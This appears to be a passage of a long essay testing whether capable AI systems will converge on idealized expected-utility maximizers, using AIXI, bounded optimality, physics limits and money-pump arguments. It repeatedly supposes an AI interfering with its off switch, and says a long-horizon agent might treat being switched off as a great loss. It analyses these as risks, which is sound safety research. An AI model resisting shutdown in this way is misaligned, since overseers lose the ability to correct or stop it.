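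Applied to AI, Butterfield's view weakens the complaint that no real system is a perfect maximizer. That complaint is like observing that no finite magnet has a true jump. It is more useful to ask how often a machine interferes with its off switch, because that question has an answer for every machine, perfect or not. But Butterfield's view also requires anyone defending the argument from idealized maximizers to describe the weaker version of the dangerous behaviour that limited agents would show, and to say roughly how capable an agent must be to show it.

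Batterman's view would give the perfect agent a bigger role in explanation. Drops usually break in the same way however they formed, and instrumental convergence is a similar claim about agents with different goals. Perhaps only the ideal case can explain why the details don't matter. But they sometimes do matter, as when a liquid drips into a much more viscous one and the shape of the break depends on how the drop began. Batterman's view also gives little support to the continuity premise, because in the cases where he thinks the limit is indispensable, the behaviour at the limit is different in kind from the behaviour approaching it.

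### What a limiting-case argument has to answer

The physics suggests four questions for anyone who reasons from a perfect agent to real ones: whether the limit exists, whether the limit's property also holds for real systems, how fast those systems approach the limit, and whether the order of limits matters.

A machine that keeps getting better may not have an end point. Biologists describe the growth of a bacterial colony with an exponential law, which becomes more accurate as the colony gets larger. But as Norton points out, for an infinite colony the law reduces to "infinity equals infinity". There could also be several end points. For example, AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfect reasoner, calculates the best action, while a machine with unlimited memory could look it up in a table.

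Even if the limit exists, systems that only approach it may not share its dangerous behaviour. Bostrom's agent makes 32 paperclips and then checks the count forever, because a perfect agent can notice any gain in probability, however small. But the standard 64-bit format for storing probabilities rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to 1, so an agent that relied on it would eventually see nothing to gain from another check. Storing the chance of a mistake instead would keep the agent checking for longer, since the same format can represent far smaller numbers near zero, but it would still stop. How dangerous the agent is depends on how much it would use up before then.

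How quickly a system approaches its limit can matter as much as what the limit is. The capsule's ratio exceeds 2 by 4/(3a + 4), so making the capsule ten times longer cuts the error to about a tenth. Suppose instead that a machine's distance from the ideal were 1 divided by the logarithm (to base 10) of the number of calculations it could do. At 10¹⁰ calculations the distance would be 0.1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 10¹⁰⁰ calculations, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The limit would exist and the property would carry over, but it would make no practical difference. Palacios (2018), in *Had We But World Enough, and Time... But We Don't!*, defends the use of infinitely many particles on the grounds that the behaviour appears not only before the limit but also at physically significant numbers of particles.

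A model may also stop being realistic on the way to its limit. Butterfield discusses a roulette wheel with alternating red and black arcs. If there are many arcs, a wheel that tends to stop on one side still gives red about half the time, because each side contains plenty of both colours. The chance of red approaches one half as the arcs get thinner, but long before the limit they would be thinner than atoms. That doesn't matter here, because the chance is very close to one half well before the arcs get that thin.

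In other cases, a system starts to behave like the ideal and then stops. As a thin film approaches a critical point, its atoms influence one another over a growing distance. At first the film behaves like a solid block, but when that distance becomes comparable to its thickness, the film begins to behave like a two-dimensional sheet. So even if today's AI systems became steadily more like maximizers for several years, they might not continue to.

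Finally, when two quantities each approach a limit, the result can depend on which limit is taken first. Batterman notes that a magnet has a true phase transition if the number of particles goes to infinity before the temperature goes to its critical value, but not if the limits are taken in the reverse order.

The same thing can happen with an agent that has time to compare N possible actions before it must choose, when its surroundings offer M. It examines a share N/M of them, or all of them if N is at least M. (The share examined is the height of Butterfield's ramp at x = 1/M.) If M is fixed at 1 million, the agent examines 1 percent of the actions when N is 10,000 and all of them once N reaches 1 million. If N is fixed at 1 million, the share falls from 100 percent to 1 percent as M grows from 1 million to 100 million, and it tends to zero as M grows further. The result therefore depends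 on the order of the limits, since the agent is perfect if N goes to infinity first but considers almost none of its options if M does.

In practice both N and M would grow. If N doubled every year and M tripled, an agent that began by examining all its options would examine only 1.7 percent of them after ten years, although it would be about a thousand times more powerful. The share is a crude measure of distance from the ideal, since a good chess program ignores most legal moves and loses little. But anyone who expects more computing power to bring machines closer to the perfect agent is assuming that their surroundings will not become complicated even faster. That is far from certain if those surroundings include other improving machines.

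## Ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power

A perfect maximizer with unlimited computing power can be defined exactly. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a formula for an agent called AIXI, which learns about an unknown world and takes the action with the highest expected reward given what it has learned. AIXI combines expected utility with a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s.

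### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where some data come from. A program ℓ bits long gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and simple explanations count for more. The probability that the data begin with a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

Suppose there were only three programs. Program A is 3 bits long and prints 1 forever. Program B is 6 bits long and prints four 1s followed by endless 0s. Program C is 4 bits long and alternates between 0 and 1. If the data so far are 1111, they rule out C. A has a weight of 1/8 and B has a weight of 1/64, so the probability that the next digit is 1 is 8/9. If the next digit is 1, it rules out B as well.

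The real method uses infinitely many programs. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, explains that its predictions rapidly converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. But no computer can carry it out, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them all. A computer can run more programs for longer, and its estimate of M(x) will rise toward the correct value, but it cannot determine how far the estimate still is from that value.

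### AIXI

AIXI adds actions and rewards. In each cycle k it takes an action a_k, then receives an observation o_k and a numerical reward r_k, until its lifetime ends at cycle m. Its rule for choosing is

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q: U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1 r_1…o_m r_m} 2^−ℓ(q)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each program q stands for a possible world, and U is the computer that runs it. The last sum adds up the weights of all the worlds that would produce a given series of observations and rewards in response to a given series of actions. The square brackets contain the total reward still to come. Further left, each Σ averages over the possible next observations and rewards, and each max reflects the assumption that AIXI will pick the best action at that step.

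For example, suppose AIXI can press one of two buttons, and only two worlds fit its experience. In the first, which takes 3 bits to describe, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing. In the second, which takes 5 bits, the left button gives 1 and the right gives 3. The weights of 1/8 and 1/32 make the first world 80 percent likely. With one press remaining, the left button has an expected reward of 1 and the right has 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so AIXI presses left. With ten presses remaining, always pressing left would yield 10. Trying the right button once, and switching to the left if it gives nothing, has an expected reward of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 9 = 13.2, so AIXI tries the right button first.

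AIXI is even further from being computable than Solomonoff induction. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI is not "limit computable", which means that no program can keep revising its answer and be sure of eventually settling on AIXI's action. One difficulty is that when two actions are equally good, improving estimates may keep switching between them forever. This makes it harder to describe computers as approaching AIXI. Leike and Hutter also found a limit-computable agent whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best, which is a better target for computers to approach.

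*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) also defines AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run. AIXItl outperforms any other agent limited to time t and space l, but its own computing time is of the order t × 2^l. If l is only 1,000 bits, 2^l is about 10³⁰¹, so researchers have had to use much rougher approximations. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) reports that one of these learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without first knowing the rules.

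### The comparison with the Carnot engine

People who study such agents often compare them to the Carnot engine. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot described an ideal engine that turns heat into work with no friction or wasted heat. No engine that runs between a hot source and a cold one can convert a larger share of the heat than

1 − T_cold / T_hot

where the temperatures are in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. Between 600 and 300 kelvins the maximum is 50 percent. An engineer whose engine reaches 35 percent knows that there are at most 15 percentage points left to gain, and can look for them in friction and leaking heat.

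Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* that probability theory sets a limit on reasoning, as the Carnot limit does on heat engines. The Carnot limit applies to every heat engine, whether or not the engineer finds it useful. Solomonoff induction revises its weights by Bayes' rule, and no other way of responding to the same evidence has a better expected score.

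Yudkowsky also compares ideal reasoning to the shortest path through a maze. A walker with no map may be wise to keep one hand on the left wall, which always leads out if walls connect the start to the exit. The shortest path still exists, and knowing how much longer the walker's route is might inspire somebody to write a mapping app. But if the walker lets go of the wall just once, to take a right turn that lies on the shortest path, they may then circle an isolated block of walls forever. This is a problem for the convergence premise, because a limited agent can do worse by copying the ideal in one more decision. Selection for getting out of mazes would not necessarily favour the walkers who agree with the ideal most often.

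A Carnot engine must run infinitely slowly to reach its maximum efficiency, so it delivers no power. In a standard simplified model, an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvins delivers the most power when its efficiency is about 29 percent. Engineers who want power therefore have a reason to accept an efficiency well below the ideal, even though the ideal correctly limits what they can achieve. Similarly, an ideal reasoner might set a limit on how well any machine can predict without showing what a real machine would do about its off switch.

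If intelligence is more like fitness than momentum, it has no counterpart to the Carnot engine. If it has one, researchers would still have to find it, understand it in depth and use it to improve machine learning before someone builds powerful AI by other means. Deep learning produces messy systems that this sort of theory may not describe well.

A more modest defence is that a solution for unlimited computing power can show what a problem consists of. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since one move does not follow from another with the certainty of arithmetic. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed that Poe was wrong in principle, because a machine could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation. No computer could do this, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before the program Deep Blue beat the world champion. AIXI likewise lets people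 ask precisely what an agent that maximizes a reward signal would do, including whether it would serve the people who designed the signal. This justifies studying AIXI, but it doesn't show that real machines will resemble it.

### Lookup tables and finite computers

In *Against strong bayesianism*, Richard Ngo argues against the idea that perfect reasoners are a guide to imperfect ones. He imagines a gigantic lookup table that lists the best action for every series of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe. For a million years, the table would act exactly like an ideal superintelligence, but nobody would study it to understand advanced AI, because it does nothing like thinking. Ngo holds that Solomonoff induction is a poor model for a similar reason. It simulates every possible universe, which makes it "a different type of thing" from reasoning that gives the same answers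 in the infinite limit.

A reader replied in the comments that the same objection would rule out the infinite systems of thermodynamics and the standard way of comparing algorithms by their speed on very large inputs, both of which are very useful. Another reader answered that people should be surprised by how well these limits work and check each new use. For example, the matrix multiplication methods that are fastest in the limit are impractical.

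A defender of the ideal can say that a machine's behaviour matters more to risk than its thinking, since a lookup table that resisted its owners would be just as dangerous as a reasoner that did. But this makes it harder to explain why real machines should end up behaving like the ideal. If they worked by a rough version of the ideal's calculation, more computing power could be expected to bring them closer to it. If they work in some other way, the evidence that they will approach the ideal has to come from their behaviour, and good performance so far may not be enough.

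In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) score agents from 0 to 1 by their average reward across all computable worlds, giving more weight to simpler worlds and less to later rewards. Their result implies that if each reward counts for 1 percent less than the one before it, an agent can come within 0.01 of AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's choices in a table for the first 459 steps and then repeating a single action forever. This agent is nearly perfect by that measure even though it stops responding to its surroundings after step 459.

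Another problem is that the best program for a computer with unlimited power may not be the best for any finite computer. If a chess player has 30 legal moves in each position and a program can examine 1.5 billion final positions, the program can look 6 moves ahead by searching every line, counting each player's moves separately. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice, can extend this to 12 moves in the best case. With unlimited power the two methods play equally well, so considering only that case would miss the advantage of pruning. Much of what people would call intelligence in a program consists of such shortcuts.

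One reply is that on a large enough finite computer the difference becomes negligible. A computer that could simulate the whole physical universe many times over would not need shortcuts. This is true unless the universe contains other agents with computers of the same size, because simulating them would take more power than the agent has. Also, nobody will ever build such a computer, and the convergence premise is about real machines, for which shortcuts account for most of the difference.

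### AIXI depends on its starting beliefs

The weight that AIXI gives each world depends on the programming language used to describe it, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The choice of language matters little for Solomonoff induction. It changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant, because new data correct the predictor whatever its initial weights. Leike and Hutter showed that this guarantee does not hold for AIXI, because AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes.

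The two buttons show how this can go wrong. Suppose a different language has a 1-bit program for a third world, in which the left button gives a reward of 1 but pressing the right button ends all reward forever. The three worlds now have weights in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1, with the new world weighted most heavily. With ten presses remaining, trying the right button is worth (16 × 0 + 4 × 9 + 1 × 30) / 21, or about 3.1, compared with 10 for staying on the left. AIXI therefore never presses the right button, and because the left button gives the same reward in all three worlds, it never learns that the danger isn't real.

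Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior and prove that one exists for any computable way of behaving. Under that prior, AIXI follows the behaviour as long as the behaviour's expected future reward stays above a small threshold chosen in advance. The behaviour could be doing nothing, or predicting only a third of the digits in a random-looking sequence correctly when guessing would get half of them right. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another prior under which AIXItl never acts.

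This weakens the danger premise in its most general form. An idealized maximizer might never touch its off switch because it started out convinced that doing so leads to disaster. Defenders can fairly answer that such a prior is contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the languages behind their examples unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one, so anyone predicting what a perfect agent would do has to say what it believes at the start. Making AIXI explore more reduces the problem, though it may then take actions that it expects to be disastrous.

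### When the agent is part of its world

AIXI affects the world only through its actions, and learns about it only through observations and rewards. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares this to the situation of Alexei, who is playing a video game. He can hold the entire game in his mind and never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a complete description of it. She is made of the same materials as everything around her, so other things can alter her, and she can alter herself.

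AIXI considers only computable worlds, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of those worlds can contain an exact copy of it. It can predict that no more reward will follow an action, but it cannot accurately represent damage to the machine it runs on, or a second AIXI with its own plans. This gap is serious because people use AIXI as an ideal to predict self-preservation and self-improvement in AI systems.

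An agent that is part of the world it reasons about faces problems that extra computing power does not solve. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that knows its own program and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Before choosing, it looks for a proof of this statement: "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0." If it finds one, it takes the $5. The statement would then be true, because the agent gets $5 and does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. So the agent can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

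The puzzle shows that researchers do not yet have a definition of the best action for an agent that can reason about itself as part of the world, even with unlimited computing power, though nobody expects this particular puzzle to ruin a real machine. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that similar failures occur in a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as something to predict. Every real machine is, like Emmy, part of the world it reasons about, so until there is an agreed definition, it is unclear what ideal real agents are supposed to approach.

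### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose a different ideal. A program that looks for the perfect chess move may find it 10⁵⁰ times too late. They therefore start with a particular machine and ask which program would do best on it:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

V is the expected utility of the results when machine M runs program l in a set of environments E. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program with the highest V of all the programs M can run. Unlike a perfect agent, a bounded-optimal agent is always possible, because its program is chosen from those the machine can run.

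One of their examples has three rules for making a decision. A quick rule takes 2 seconds and makes choices worth 0.2 on average, a medium rule takes 5 seconds and averages 0.5, and a thorough rule takes 7 seconds and averages 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds. The thorough rule has only a 30 percent chance of finishing in time, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The medium rule is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence of the three rules does better. If the machine were more than 20 percent faster, the thorough rule would beat the medium one, so better hardware can change which program is best.

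The best program need not work like a maximizer internally. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as part of the designer's problem and say that the agent need not represent it. In their main application, a mail-sorting machine, the best program runs a series of neural networks that read addresses. Like a chess program that only moves pieces, it has no reason to prevent itself from being switched off. But if the job were to run a company for ten years, a fixed list of rules would probably do badly, and the best program might well make plans that included staying switched on. Whether a bounded-optimal agent is dangerous depends on its task, its machine and its capabilities.

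Bounded optimality also gives a more exact definition of being close to the ideal. Russell and Subramanian count a program as close if, on a machine k times faster, it would do at least as well in complex environments as any other program does on the original machine. The test means little if k is enormous. For example, AIXItl would need a machine about 10³⁰¹ times faster to match every program of up to 1,000 bits. Russell and Subramanian suspect that starting with a perfect but slow method and speeding it up may be a bad way to find the best program.

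Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* describes a similar dispute among philosophers about human reasoning. Jennifer Carr objects that standards for limited thinkers depend on an arbitrary choice of which limits excuse a mistake. David Thorstad replies that the relevant limits are the fixed features of a thinker's mind, such as working memory capacity. Carr's objection has less force for computers, because engineers can measure their speed and memory.

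Limits on computing can also change how agents treat one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. If perfect reasoners know that they will play 100 rounds, they will betray each other in the last one, since they can't be punished afterward. That leaves no reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem showing that players with limited memory can sustain cooperation for essentially the whole game, as long as the number of memory states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. In a long enough game, this limit still allows a very large memory.

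## Whether optimization removes incoherence

The main argument for the convergence premise is that inconsistent preferences sometimes lead an agent to waste resources, and any process that favours successful agents should tend to remove that waste. If the process removes enough of it, the agent should end up coherent, or at least look coherent to the people studying it.

### Paying to go in circles

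Eliezer Yudkowsky's fullest statement of the argument is *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanations about AI and mathematics. It begins with an agent that prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. Starting in Berkeley, the agent pays $50 for a taxi to San Francisco, another $50 to go on to San Jose, and another $50 to return to Berkeley. It is back where it started with $150 less, and its preferences would lead it to make the same trip again. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. The agent's preferences about cities conflict, but as long as it consistently wants money, it would have done better to stay in Berkeley. Yudkowsky adapted the example from Omohundro, whose traveller circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago.

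An agent that can see the whole series coming will not go all the way round if it gets only one chance to take each ride. It knows that a ride to San Jose would lead to another ride back to Berkeley, leaving it $150 poorer, and it would rather be in San Francisco and $50 poorer. So it takes the first taxi and refuses the second. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a different series of offers that does work on an agent with foresight. Applied to the three cities, it runs like this:

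- The agent is in Berkeley, and someone offers to let it stay there for $50, with no further offers.
- If it declines, it can have a free ride to San Jose.
- If it declines that too, it can have a free ride to San Francisco, or stay in Berkeley for nothing.

The agent reasons backward. It would accept the last offer, because it prefers San Francisco to Berkeley. Declining San Jose would therefore take it to San Francisco, so it would accept San Jose, which it likes better than San Francisco. This means that declining the first offer would take it to San Jose, so it pays $50 to be in Berkeley instead. It could have stayed in Berkeley for nothing by declining all three offers.

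Foresight therefore does not fully protect an agent with circular preferences. But this trap requires somebody who knows the agent's preferences and can make the right offers in the right order. An exploiter can also succeed by repeating each refused offer. Gustafsson shows that, with three offers in all, an agent that trusts itself to choose rationally later will still pay for something it could have kept for nothing. Optimization that made the agent better at planning could prevent some of its losses without making its preferences any less circular.

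Coherence also rules out some choices that seem quite reasonable. In a simplified version of a puzzle known as the Allais paradox, most people choose a certain $1 million over a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most people also choose a 9 percent chance of $5 million over a 10 percent chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that

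U($1 million) > 0.9 × U($5 million)

and the second implies that 0.09 × U($5 million) > 0.1 × U($1 million), which is the opposite.

Yudkowsky turns this into a loss by adding a switch and two ten-sided dice. The 10 percent gamble pays if the first die shows 9. The 9 percent gamble pays if the first die shows 9 and the second shows anything but 0. The switch starts at the 10 percent gamble, and a person with the usual preferences pays a penny to move it to the 9 percent gamble. If the first die then shows 9, the choice is between $1 million for certain and a 90 percent chance of $5 million, so the person pays another penny to move the switch back. If the first die shows anything else, the person wins nothing either way and has wasted one penny.

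Money pumps do not support every part of expected utility theory equally well. The standard theorem rests on four axioms, and *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) points out that nobody has found a full money pump for one of them, continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a risk of some dreaded outcome, however tiny the risk. This may be unwise, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) also disputes the money pump for completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options.

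### What people can predict

The next step in the Arbital argument is that strong and general optimization removes losses that are easy to notice, even if nobody involved has heard of coherence. An agent that plans will want to keep its $150, training that rewards success will reinforce versions of the agent that keep it, and programmers who see the taxi bills will change the program. Someone who doesn't know which of these processes will shape an agent can still expect the circling to stop, if stopping it doesn't take too much computation.

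Yudkowsky does not expect any bounded agent to be perfectly coherent, because that would take more computation than it has. Under the rules of probability, two statements are never more likely to be true together than either is alone. But suppose someone asks an agent how likely a theorem is to be true, and then how likely it is that both the theorem and a certain lemma (a smaller result that helps to prove it) are true. The lemma may suggest a proof that the agent had not thought of, so even a very advanced agent could give a higher probability the second time.

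The conclusion is therefore that people will not be able to predict any particular large failure of coherence in an advanced agent. Shah accepts the reason for this, which is that the agent could also spot any such failure and would find it worth fixing.

The claim that an agent will look coherent to less capable observers is much weaker than the claim that it is a perfect maximizer. A beginner watching a chess champion cannot tell which move will be a mistake, but the champion does make mistakes, and a stronger chess program can find them. The beginner is right to bet on the champion against another beginner, but has no reason to think that the champion chooses the moves a perfect player would.

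Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument has a further, unstated step: if people cannot predict an agent's particular failures, they should reason about it as though it were coherent. He knew of no relevant case where this step fails, but it might fail over a long series of decisions. Suppose an agent has a 1,000-step plan and a 1 percent chance at each step of making a choice that conflicts with the others. Nobody can predict which steps will go wrong, but the chance that none will is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Unless the agent can notice and repair its mistakes, an observer who treated it as coherent would greatly overestimate its chance of carrying out the plan.

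### The exceptions Yudkowsky allows

Some incoherence may do no damage, in which case removing it would not be worth even a tiny amount of computation. For example, an agent could have circular preferences among three shades of grey but never give up anything to get one of them. A training process might also overlook a particular kind of incoherence, though it would persist only if the agent left it in place too. Yudkowsky thinks it very likely that the argument fails for at least some unusual designs for highly capable minds. There might even be something better than probability theory and expected utility, since humans have not been around long enough to rule it out.

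A system could also be powerful without strong optimization. For example, people might run known algorithms on an enormous amount of computing power and prevent the resulting system from modifying itself or building other agents. Yudkowsky and alexei (2015), in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, give two reasons to doubt that this will happen. The practical ways of making a powerful agent tend to involve strong optimization, and a powerful agent would probably optimize itself. The exception requires both reasons to fail, and they expect the second to be harder to defeat.

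Yudkowsky estimated a 75 percent chance that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been under strong, general optimization pressure. That estimate doesn't cover whether the pressure would make the agent appear coherent. Someone who put the chance of that at 80 percent would get 60 percent for the two together. The scope of the 75 percent is also unclear, because a system that became powerful by running known algorithms on huge computers would count as an exception, even though some known algorithms, such as those navigation programs use to find short routes, are already highly optimized for their task.

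The Arbital article advises forecasters not to describe advanced agents as making specific, visible errors of coherence. It also advises people trying to build AI safely not to let their plans depend on the AI becoming coherent, unless they have other safeguards.

### Coherence as a force

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) asks whether something pushes advanced agents toward coherence, rather than whether they must be coherent. Grace identifies three ways this could happen. An agent may have an incentive to reform its own preferences, its makers may have an incentive to make it more coherent (by design or by selecting for success), and coherent agents may have a competitive advantage over incoherent ones.

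One complaint about coherence is that any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace replies that coherence depends on what an agent actually prefers as well as on what it does. Suppose an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 a week by agreeing that the owner will use the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $1 a week more than for the basic membership, in return for morning classes they can't attend. An observer could suppose that the program wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it really wants good memberships and low bills, and weighs them inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change.

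Grace makes the same point with two couples in parked cars. The first couple is enjoying sitting in the car. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, so their car is more likely to drive off.

How an agent's goals change as it becomes more coherent matters for AI risk. Grace guesses that pressure for coherence makes agents pursue more forcefully the sorts of things they already wanted. If an agent treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls, Grace expects reform to leave it with a fixed price of about twelve, and it is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire. It will also waste less effort. An incoherent agent is like two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping the driver's seat. They will not get as far in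 any direction as either would alone.

No one knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and they still fail the Allais test. Grace warns against reading too much into this, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans just as long to learn, and how hard it is for an agent to become more coherent depends on the means it has for changing itself.

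According to AI Impacts, an agent will make itself coherent only if it detects its incoherence, stands to lose enough to make the problem a priority, treats the loss as a reason to become coherent, and can alter its preferences. The traveller might not meet the third condition. Back in Berkeley, it could decide that the $150 was well spent, since each ride was worth its fare. And if the traveller builds a coherent successor, the successor has to reverse one of the traveller's three preferences. If the successor prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, for example, it will pay for a taxi from San Francisco to Berkeley, which the original traveller considers a change for the worse. Bales uses a case like this to argue that an incoherent AI may have a reason not to make its successors coherent.

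Makers may have an incentive to give an AI its owner's preferences, rather than to make it coherent. If an owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the owner has a reason to fix the AI, even if its preferences are perfectly coherent and happen to include a fondness for Tuesdays. Matching the AI's preferences to the owner's would make it only as coherent as the owner is. This incentive therefore gives little support to the idea that a machine will become ever more single-minded about a goal nobody chose.

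Competition can also protect agents with incoherent preferences. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv 2007) shows that competitive markets shield consumers from many forms of exploitation, even when their preferences are nonstandard. A monopolist could exploit these consumers, but competition eliminates the extra profit. An AI with circular preferences might therefore be safest from exploitation in a crowded market, even though one might expect the pressure on it to be greatest there.

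### When repairs stop paying

Food purchases provide some evidence of how much incoherence costs. Suppose that coffee costs $3 and tea $2 one week, and a household buys coffee. The next week the prices are swapped, and it buys tea. Each week it passes up a cheaper drink that it preferred in the other week. A trader who could buy each drink at $2 and sell it to the household at $3 would make $2 on the household's $6 of spending, or 33 percent.

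Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, applied this kind of calculation to two years of supermarket purchases by 494 American households and found inconsistencies in 396 of them. But an imaginary trader could typically have extracted only about 6 percent of a household's food spending, or $12.80 at the average monthly spending of $213, so most households had little to gain from becoming consistent. They could not rule out that errors in the recorded prices explained the inconsistencies, though their test was prone to miss real ones.

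Exploiters may be rarer still. Bales notes that they would have to know an agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and be able to supply what it wants. If an agent had circular preferences involving a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral could exploit them. An exploiter could also take advantage of a perfectly coherent agent through fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market. Engineers might therefore protect an AI better by teaching it about finance than by making its preferences coherent.

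Coherence can also take a lot of computation. With 26 shopping periods for each household, Echenique and colleagues calculated that there were about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles of purchases. Fast methods can detect whether a household is inconsistent, but they are not enough to calculate exactly how much money each inconsistency could cost it.

A designer can prevent circular preferences without checking for cycles by giving every option a score and having the agent pick the highest. This works well until choices affect one another. A trip that involves 20 yes-or-no decisions has 1,048,576 possible combinations, each needing its own score. Scoring the 20 decisions separately is far easier, but it ignores how they interact, such as a late flight making the airport hotel more useful. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) shows that if an agent's choices are feasible to compute and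 obey the axioms of expected utility, they look like the choices of someone who treats connected decisions separately in a similar way. An agent with limited computing power can be objectively better off using rules of thumb that would not look rational to an outside observer.

Camara's result is a problem for the claim that an advanced agent will have removed any incoherence that people can predict. An agent may easily find a flaw and still be better off keeping it. For example, suppose Alice, Bob and Carol make up a company's board. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, although each member's preferences are consistent. The problem is easy to see, and letting Alice decide would solve it. Bales points out that many boards vote by majority anyway, despite fierce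 commercial competition, presumably because exploitation isn't much of a danger or because the benefits of voting outweigh that danger.

Greater intelligence may even make coherence harder, because an agent that makes finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. Bales cites a finding that many nonhuman animals at least roughly satisfy axioms that humans violate.

Training can also reward incoherent behaviour. Suppose engineers train a travel assistant by asking customers to rate each taxi ride separately. A customer with circular preferences among three places gives every ride top marks, so the assistant learns to book the full circle. More training of the same kind makes it do so more reliably. The wasted spending would stop only if the engineers also scored the customer's total spending, or if the assistant had some other reason to limit it.

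The pressure to remove incoherence can disappear. For example, suppose a booking program has three circular preferences, will be used for one year, and needs $200 of computing to find and remove each one.

| Circular preference among | Expected times it comes up | Loss each time | Expected loss in the year | Worth $200 to repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby cities | 12 | $150 | $1,800 | Yes |
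| Airlines | 0.5 | $300 | $150 | No |
| Hotels in a country its owner almost never visits | 0.001 | $600 | $0.60 | No |

Repairing the first of the three circular preferences removes 92 percent of the expected losses and leaves the other two in place. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the airline preference is worth repairing too, but the hotel preference is not until a repair costs less than 60 cents. But if a dishonest hotel owner discovered the third preference and could exploit it every week, the expected loss would rise to $31,200, and the program's owner should pay for the repair at once.

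Bales thinks a modest version of the argument survives these objections. In this version, optimization will push AI systems toward coherence, especially in situations that they are likely to encounter and that carry a serious risk of exploitation, but it will not necessarily bring them very close to full coherence.

For AI risk, it matters a great deal whether the chance to interfere with an off switch is one of those situations. Training that scores each booking separately would penalize the program almost nothing for letting someone switch it off between bookings. But an agent that had plans spanning many years and could revise itself might count being switched off as an enormous loss. It would then have reason to remove any inconsistency that made it allow this, however rarely the occasion arose. The pressure for coherence that Grace describes is therefore most worrying in an agent that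 already has long-term goals, and it does not explain how an agent would come to have them.

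## What a coherent agent need not be

A coherent agent need not resemble the paperclip maximizer in the respects that worry people. It may have nothing that people would ordinarily call a goal, and some agents that nobody can exploit do not maximize expected utility. The convergence premise could therefore fail even if optimization removed every inconsistency from an AI system's preferences, including those that barely harm the system.

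### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem that connects coherence with expected utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are options that can lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
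- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30 percent chance of X to a 30 percent chance of Y when it would otherwise get Z in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero and below one.
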